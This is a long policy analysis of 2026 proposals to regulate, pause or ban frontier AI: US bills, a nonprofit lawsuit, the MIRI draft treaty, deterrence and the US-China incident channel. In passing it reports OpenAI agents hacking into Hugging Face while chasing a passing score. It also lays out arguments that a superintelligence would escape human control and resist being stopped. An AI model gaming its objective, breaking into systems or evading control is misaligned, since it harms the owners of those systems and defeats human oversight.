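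The election did not give Democrats enough votes to pass laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them if every member votes. If Trump blocked the SAFE AI Act for the rest of his term and his successor signed it in January 2029, its main measures would begin in July 2030.

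Trump signed the White House accord, and the task force he created afterwards has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Trump might accept a bill that required such audits more readily than one that created licences.

Republican support may also depend on preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, listed three Republicans and three Democrats behind the bill at its introduction. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place, although Trahan is still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three main bills with a sponsor from each party. Its one Republican sponsor, Maloy, likes that it would let Utah set its own safeguards.

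Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Schiff, Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs have competing bills, and Lieu is drafting another on testing and audits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

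A bill limited to disclosure and outside audits is a possible compromise. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, who sees support for both measures among large developers and safety advocates. Such a bill could pass sooner than a broader one, but it would not require licences or limit the pace of development.

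### Costs, incumbents and outdated thresholds

Opponents argue that these laws would cripple a valuable industry. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

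The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their bill affects only a few very large companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Even if the evaluations cost it $50 million a year, that would be at most 1.5% of its average annual AI spending. The objection has more force against the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, because a company might have to hold back a finished model for months under them, and that delay would cost more than paperwork.

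Size-based tiers would spare start-ups the heaviest duties, as Anthropic's June thresholds would, but incumbents would keep some advantage. A large company can build good relations with the regulator and the licensed verifiers before a newcomer needs its first approval, so licensing is again the greater concern. Verifiers might also go easy on a company that hires them. To limit this risk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and require an annual report to Congress on their independence.

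The criticism that thresholds become outdated quickly is harder to answer. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so many of them probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. Its regulator could raise the threshold if cheaper computing brought harmless models above it, but could not lower it to cover dangerous models below it.

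The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million of computation instead of a number of operations. At $3.60 per chip per hour, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $100 million to reach 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds would roughly coincide. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as much computation and the bill would exempt larger models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which could correct this if officials kept up with prices. The EU's arrangement is the most flexible because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities justify it.

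Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it relies less on fixed rules than critics suppose. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that legislators should rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes, rather than try to write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. Verifiers can change their tests faster than Congress can amend a statute, but they would assess only the companies the statute covers. Congress would therefore still need to let the regulator lower the threshold for coverage.

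## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners and legislators want to ban superintelligence. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban, and in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to impose one. Their bill would probably also outlaw some models that companies already use and sell, and its sponsors seem to intend this.

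### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not cover weaker systems. Unlike the pause requested in the institute's 2023 letter, the prohibition has no set length.

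More than 50,000 people had signed the call for a prohibition when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the list of signatories that autumn, and the count later passed 71,000. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. Among them are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Prince Harry, who is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

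A law could not use the two conditions for lifting the ban, consensus and buy-in, without defining them more precisely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' estimates of the risk were more than a hundred times apart. If consensus required the most worried experts to agree, the ban might never end. If it required only two-thirds of researchers, the ban could end while a large minority still expected a disaster. "Buy-in" might mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress.

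The institute, which campaigns for a ban, also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combines people who want nobody to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who want nobody to develop it at all. Some who agreed with the statement might not support a law that carries prison sentences.

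The statement soon influenced legislation. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. By September, according to Perrigo (2026), bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as any system that meets either of two tests, one of capability and one of danger.

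The sponsors described these tests differently on the two dates. The table compares their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with the later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Capability test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
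| 23 September | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

The first version would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. It might have covered existing systems too, since more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AI had already reached a similar standard. The second version is narrower, but it would still ban a system that was slightly better than people in most domains, whereas superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds the best of them.

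In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) concludes that no current model meets the definition, because even the best ones fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. This is weak evidence, since a model could fail at some of an intern's tasks and still exceed people in most domains. Ganglani also points out that a narrow system could meet only the danger test, such as one that could design a catastrophic pathogen but do little else.

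The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in less than twelve days. After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

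The pause would last as long as it took to set up the department. If that took the 18 months the SAFE AI Act allows for most of its measures, companies would lose at least that much time. The president would also choose the department's secretary. In a speech to the United Nations quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump promised to "only encourage superintelligence", though he may have meant AI in general. A secretary who shared his views could end the pause quickly with weak rules, while one who opposed AI could prolong it by never finishing the rules.

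The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

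Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks "we shouldn't be playing such games". He expects superintelligence to go either extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

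The House and Senate versions are still in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill, but it would face the same filibuster and veto as milder bills and would have less Republican support than those bills.

### Whether the ban would cover today's models

The bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, including for use inside a company, a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this ban would outlaw models the leading companies already have.

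The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason thinks "automate" is an easier test to meet, because it has no such qualifier.

That depends on how much of the research a model must automate. AI already writes most of the code at several companies, which may be enough if automating part of the research counts. If a model must automate all of it, today's models probably do not qualify, because they still struggle to invent new methods and people direct most of the work.

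The bill also lists the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could do this, so a court could apply the ban to them without relying on a forecast about superintelligence. Reason is therefore right that the bill would cover some current models, whatever "automate" means.

The sponsors' statements suggest that this is deliberate. Their press release lists hacking and automated AI research among models' existing abilities, and Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in AI development. To Sanders and Casar, a ban that allowed these capabilities would come too late. The department could also supervise the removal of such capabilities, which suggests that a company might be able to keep a model once they are removed.

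A model that writes good software can use the same skill to help a bank maintain its payment system and to write code for AI experiments. A company may be unable to remove one ability without damaging the other. The ban on possession could also affect a business that had only downloaded such a model.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People act recklessly when they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. An engineer who read Jakub Pachocki's warning that new models may have surprising abilities and then trained one might struggle to argue that an illegal ability was unforeseeable.

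### Casar's narrower ban

On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview that the podcast *Machine Gods* released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" to stop unchecked recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it. He called the bill an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republicans.

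A ban on certain uses of a model would avoid some problems of a ban on capabilities. Under a ban on uses, a company could keep selling a coding model as long as it did not let the model run AI research by itself. This approach is close to Dario Amodei's position on automated research.

But Casar has yet to say exactly what the ban would cover. When asked on the podcast how it would work, he pointed to his larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. If the new bill banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve every step without understanding any of it. If it banned all AI that greatly speeds up research, Anthropic might immediately have to change how it works. The SAFE AI Act's requirement of "meaningful human oversight" falls between these two, and a regulator with evaluators inside the companies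 could check whether the oversight was real.

### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Congress has not enacted such a ban.

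The case relies on California's unfair competition law, Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. The law covers unlawful and unfair business practices in general, so the nonprofits don't need a statute that specifically bans dangerous AI. They argue that the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is, roughly, a harm to the health or enjoyment of a whole community. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint relies on both past incidents and possible future harm.

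The nonprofits also cite the companies' own warnings. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Another California law bars the companies from escaping responsibility by arguing that their agents acted on their own.

Private plaintiffs can sue under Section 17200 only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

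A freeze is much harder to obtain. California courts can decline to apply this law when doing so would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies can point out that state legislators chose transparency rules over a halt. The judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't agree on. Even a successful freeze would leave Microsoft and every Chinese developer free to continue. A judge might be more willing to order better containment during tests, because that would address break-ins that have already happened.

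State officials have asked courts for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October and want it to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The order those eight states want would resemble Casar's narrower ban but apply only to OpenAI.

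### The argument that there may be no second try

CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes a claim by nonprofits that there is "no reliable method to control" the companies' AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long studied the problem, start from a similar premise and make the strongest case for prohibition. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

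Proposals to prohibit superintelligence begin with how companies make AI. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. Engineers do not write the model's goals into it, and nobody can yet read the resulting goals from those numbers. A model that behaves well in training could have many different goals, including some that would lead it to behave very differently once it had more options.

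Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex and sweet food rather than a desire to spread their genes. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A superintelligent system could likewise satisfy its goals in ways its developers never saw in training, and few of those ways would require keeping people alive. Instrumental convergence would also give it reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from stopping it.

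People usually make dangerous technology safe by learning from failures, as they did with aircraft. Researchers can practise on systems weaker than a superintelligence, but those systems can't defeat everyone who tries to stop them. The first system able to do so will have a choice that no earlier system really had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. They argue that if researchers' safeguards fail against the first superintelligence, nobody will be left to improve them.

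Evidence from current models fits part of this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a passing score in ways OpenAI had not intended. But people discovered the attack, studied it and improved their safeguards. If AI advances in small steps, there may be many more such warnings, and each new system may be similar enough to the last for the lessons to still apply. The comparison with evolution is also weaker if, as Amodei expects, models pick up humanlike motivations.

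These replies are good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but a case for prohibition doesn't require certainty. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, giving up superintelligence counts as a loss of 10,000, and a ban would halve the risk of extinction. Under the break-even rule, the ban is justified if the risk without it is above 2%. The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%, which would justify the ban on these numbers. But the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and the main objections concern how much would be lost by giving up superintelligence and how much a ban would reduce the risk.

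### Lost benefits, rivals and definitions

Prohibiting superintelligence could mean giving up enormous benefits. LEAP's median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If some of that difference depends on AI that far exceeds human ability, a permanent ban would shorten many lives. A prohibition with conditions, such as the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, would only delay these benefits, and it would still allow narrow medical systems like Microsoft's. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would hold back more benefits in the short run, because it covers all large models, including ones meant for medicine.

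Rivals might also carry on despite a ban. According to RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thinks China is "unlikely to follow" if the United States stops. In the example above, a one-country ban that removed 1% of the risk instead of half would break even only if extinction were otherwise certain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can win this race, because a superintelligence would escape control whichever country built it, so they want a worldwide ban. Sanders and Casar would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, but their domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached.

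Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country but supports a federal AI agency. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people know more about regulation and alignment. A pause would still delay superintelligence while leaving open whether to ban it permanently, though a long pause in one country would also let rivals catch up.

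Defining what to ban is a more fundamental problem. If a law bans only finished superintelligence, officials may identify an illegal system too late to stop it, but a law that bans earlier warning signs will also cover useful products, as Sanders and Casar's bill does. Ganglani describes the same dilemma. Legislators can partly avoid it by restricting things they can count, such as computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares would do this by putting even small clusters of advanced chips under supervision. But a compute limit has to keep falling as training methods improve, and each reduction restricts more work that is harmless.

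### Whether the case depends on a short timeline

The central argument for prohibition doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't predict the date, and their reasoning would apply equally to a system built in 2028 or 2060. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could support a ban today, and the ban would impose little burden for many years because nobody could build what it forbids. Someone who trusts the companies to control superintelligence would have no reason to support a ban, even if they expected it in 2028.

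A long timeline makes it more attractive to delay a ban. Researchers might solve the alignment problem in the meantime, and legislators could write a better definition once they knew what kind of system they were banning. But by then, many businesses might depend on the models a ban would affect.

The case for the immediate measures depends much more on timing. A pause on every model above 10^25 operations would stop valuable work straight away, which is hard to justify if dangerous systems are decades off. Casar's narrower ban is easier to defend under uncertainty because it would mainly restrict companies close to automating their own research. If that point is many years away, the ban would have little effect on them in the meantime, provided it still let people use AI as an assistant.

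## Proposals for an international agreement

A national ban such as Sanders and Casar's could not stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence. Some researchers therefore want an international agreement, starting with the United States and China. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It would prohibit large training runs worldwide and let inspectors into data centres. Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports anything close to it, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

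### Why neither side wants to slow down alone

The US and China may each prefer a world in which everyone slows down, but fear that slowing down alone would let the other take the lead. The table illustrates this with invented scores, where higher is better. Each cell lists the US score first, then China's.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

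The United States and China face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other races or slows down, so both race, even though both would be better off if they both slowed down. Rival companies face the same dilemma, which is why their employees asked for tools to slow development together.

Now suppose both countries agree to slow down, and each has a 90% chance of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing and keep up. A country that cheats then gets 1 nine times out of ten and 4 the rest of the time, an average of 1.3, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. With these scores, cheating is worse on average than keeping the agreement once the chance of detection is above one-third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be above 78%.

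Verification helps because it gives each country a reason to expect the other to comply. Even with good verification, a country that is certain the other will cheat should still race.

The scores are based on the assumption that the winner could control what it built. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this in a paper described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. A government that agreed with them would rate a secret lead below 3 and would have no reason to cheat, even without inspectors. But Trump expects the winner to gain a great deal, so an agreement he would accept probably needs strong verification.

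### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles. An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and each could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore want the limits to apply everywhere.

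The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach this limit in about 28 hours. Some models that predate the draft took more compute than this to train, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

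People could keep using existing models, but developers could train those models further with at most 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's technical staff could also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limit is low partly because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and partly to allow for improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

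The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think it might need to last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of solving the relevant problems.

### Tracking chips

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are.

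Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. This is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. But monitors would also have to cover China's growing chip industry.

At the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Slow network cables would hinder training more than they would hinder running a finished model, because training with current methods needs far more communication between chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

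### Restrictions on research

The same threefold yearly gain would weaken the limit on chips, because after about two years, two chips could do work that now takes 16. Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

The draft agreement would restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough for governments to watch a large share of them.

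Restricting research is one of the most intrusive parts of the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea. It could also face legal trouble in the United States. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company, but the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech.

A government could also misuse the power to track researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to worry about the race, but the agreement would still need safeguards against abuse by its members.

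### Inspections and states that refuse

A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could investigate further with their own intelligence services, but it could still keep inspectors out.

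Countries that refused to join would not be able to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would have agreed in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

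A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Enforcement would be even harder against China or the United States, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

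### What inspectors could check today

The table summarises how well present methods could verify each part of the draft, based mainly on Scher and colleagues' own assessment.

| What inspectors would look for | Main methods | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with 10,000 or more H100s | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Probably |
| Clusters of about 1,000 | Sales records, inspections | Uncertain |
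| Clusters of fewer than 100 | Whistleblowers, monitoring of the black market | Difficult |
| Banned training at a declared site | Inspectors, cameras, slow network cables | Probably, with constant access |
| Dangerous work by finished models | Monitoring of how people use them | Uncertain |
| Research by a few people on ordinary computers | Interviews, whistleblowers | Often impossible |

Smuggling adds to the difficulty, since Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably entered China illegally. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about four months but would need 32 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A small secret project could therefore break the rules but not match the largest training runs, unless its methods were much better.

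Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues think a determined government could probably defeat the security of today's chips, and they expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

Verification has become harder since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, so how people used finished models mattered less. METR has since estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, inspectors would also need to know whether permitted models were being used for banned research, which would require much more intrusive checks.

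### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, summarise its central claim that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on power supplies as examples of such sabotage.

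Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of 4 that a country hopes to get by racing alone. Deterrence of this kind requires neither a treaty nor trust, so it could begin while the two governments still disagreed about almost everything.

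To deter a rival, a country has to know what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than advocates of deterrence assume. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre but not whether researchers inside have found a much better training method. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

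Both sides also have to know which actions would trigger an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers drawing the line at an advanced level of hacking ability. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, outside testers could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, so a foreign intelligence service would probably struggle to tell when a model had crossed such a line.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* casts doubt on whether sabotage would stop progress long enough to make the threat credible. A company whose training run failed might restart from a backup. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles might be the only threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI for a while rather than stop it permanently.

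Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to attack threatening projects with or without a written doctrine, and that suitable precautions could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. MIRI is promoting its own plan, which also allows military force as a last resort. The advantage of MIRI's plan over deterrence is that inspectors would gather evidence first and both sides would have agreed on what was forbidden. Deterrence is more realistic politically, but its main weaknesses come from the lack of inspections and agreed rules.

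### The US–China incident channel

In New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, both governments said they would set up the channel and start a formal dialogue on AI, with the next round in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

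A proposed hotline between the US and China might carry warnings about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or about an accident that the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. For example, if American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an act of war. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agency would run it.

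A government can only report AI incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, although Trump's task force is considering one. OpenAI took three months to tell Australia about a break-in, and a similar delay in telling Washington would also delay any warning to Beijing over the hotline.

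The channel also doesn't help verify a slowdown, so the choices in the payoff table stay the same. But Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately to prepare for a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support for now.

### American and Chinese views of global rules

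Between the Bessent talks and the summit, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over "superintelligence", as the administration uses the word. According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), he saw no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structures". He wanted each country to write its own rules. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation.

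The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios said much the same in February, so his speech was not just a reaction to the summer's calls for a slowdown. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he accepts international discussion. His position could allow a hotline, but not an international body that could block a training run.

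China is more open to global institutions. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's. China has also called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. But such an organisation would not necessarily slow AI development, and China reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown.

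Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The complaint has some basis. The last of the three steps in Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". But Amodei writes in the same essay that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and he wants to preserve America's lead during the slowdown. China could see this as a request to stay in second place. It may also have attacked the plan simply because it does not want to slow down, and its reaction does not show what it would do if offered equal terms.

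### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggests that the United States create a standards body first and let other countries build on it. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

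The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models are frontier models. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* says companies would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models could be required to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or evade safeguards. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework*.

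Altman called it "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk later backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the heads of four leading American developers have supported some form of coordination. Federal oversight might also reduce the antitrust risk of slowing down together, though that would depend on the law establishing it.

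ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why China would follow an American body. The only incentive in Hassabis's plan is access to the US market, which is valuable but would not influence a developer that sold its models elsewhere. A Chinese company could also publish its weights without the body's approval. Like the MONITOR Act, the plan focuses on release, so it would do little to prevent accidents during training. It could produce common tests that a later treaty might adopt, but it would not verify what happens in Chinese data centres.

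### How export controls help and hinder cooperation

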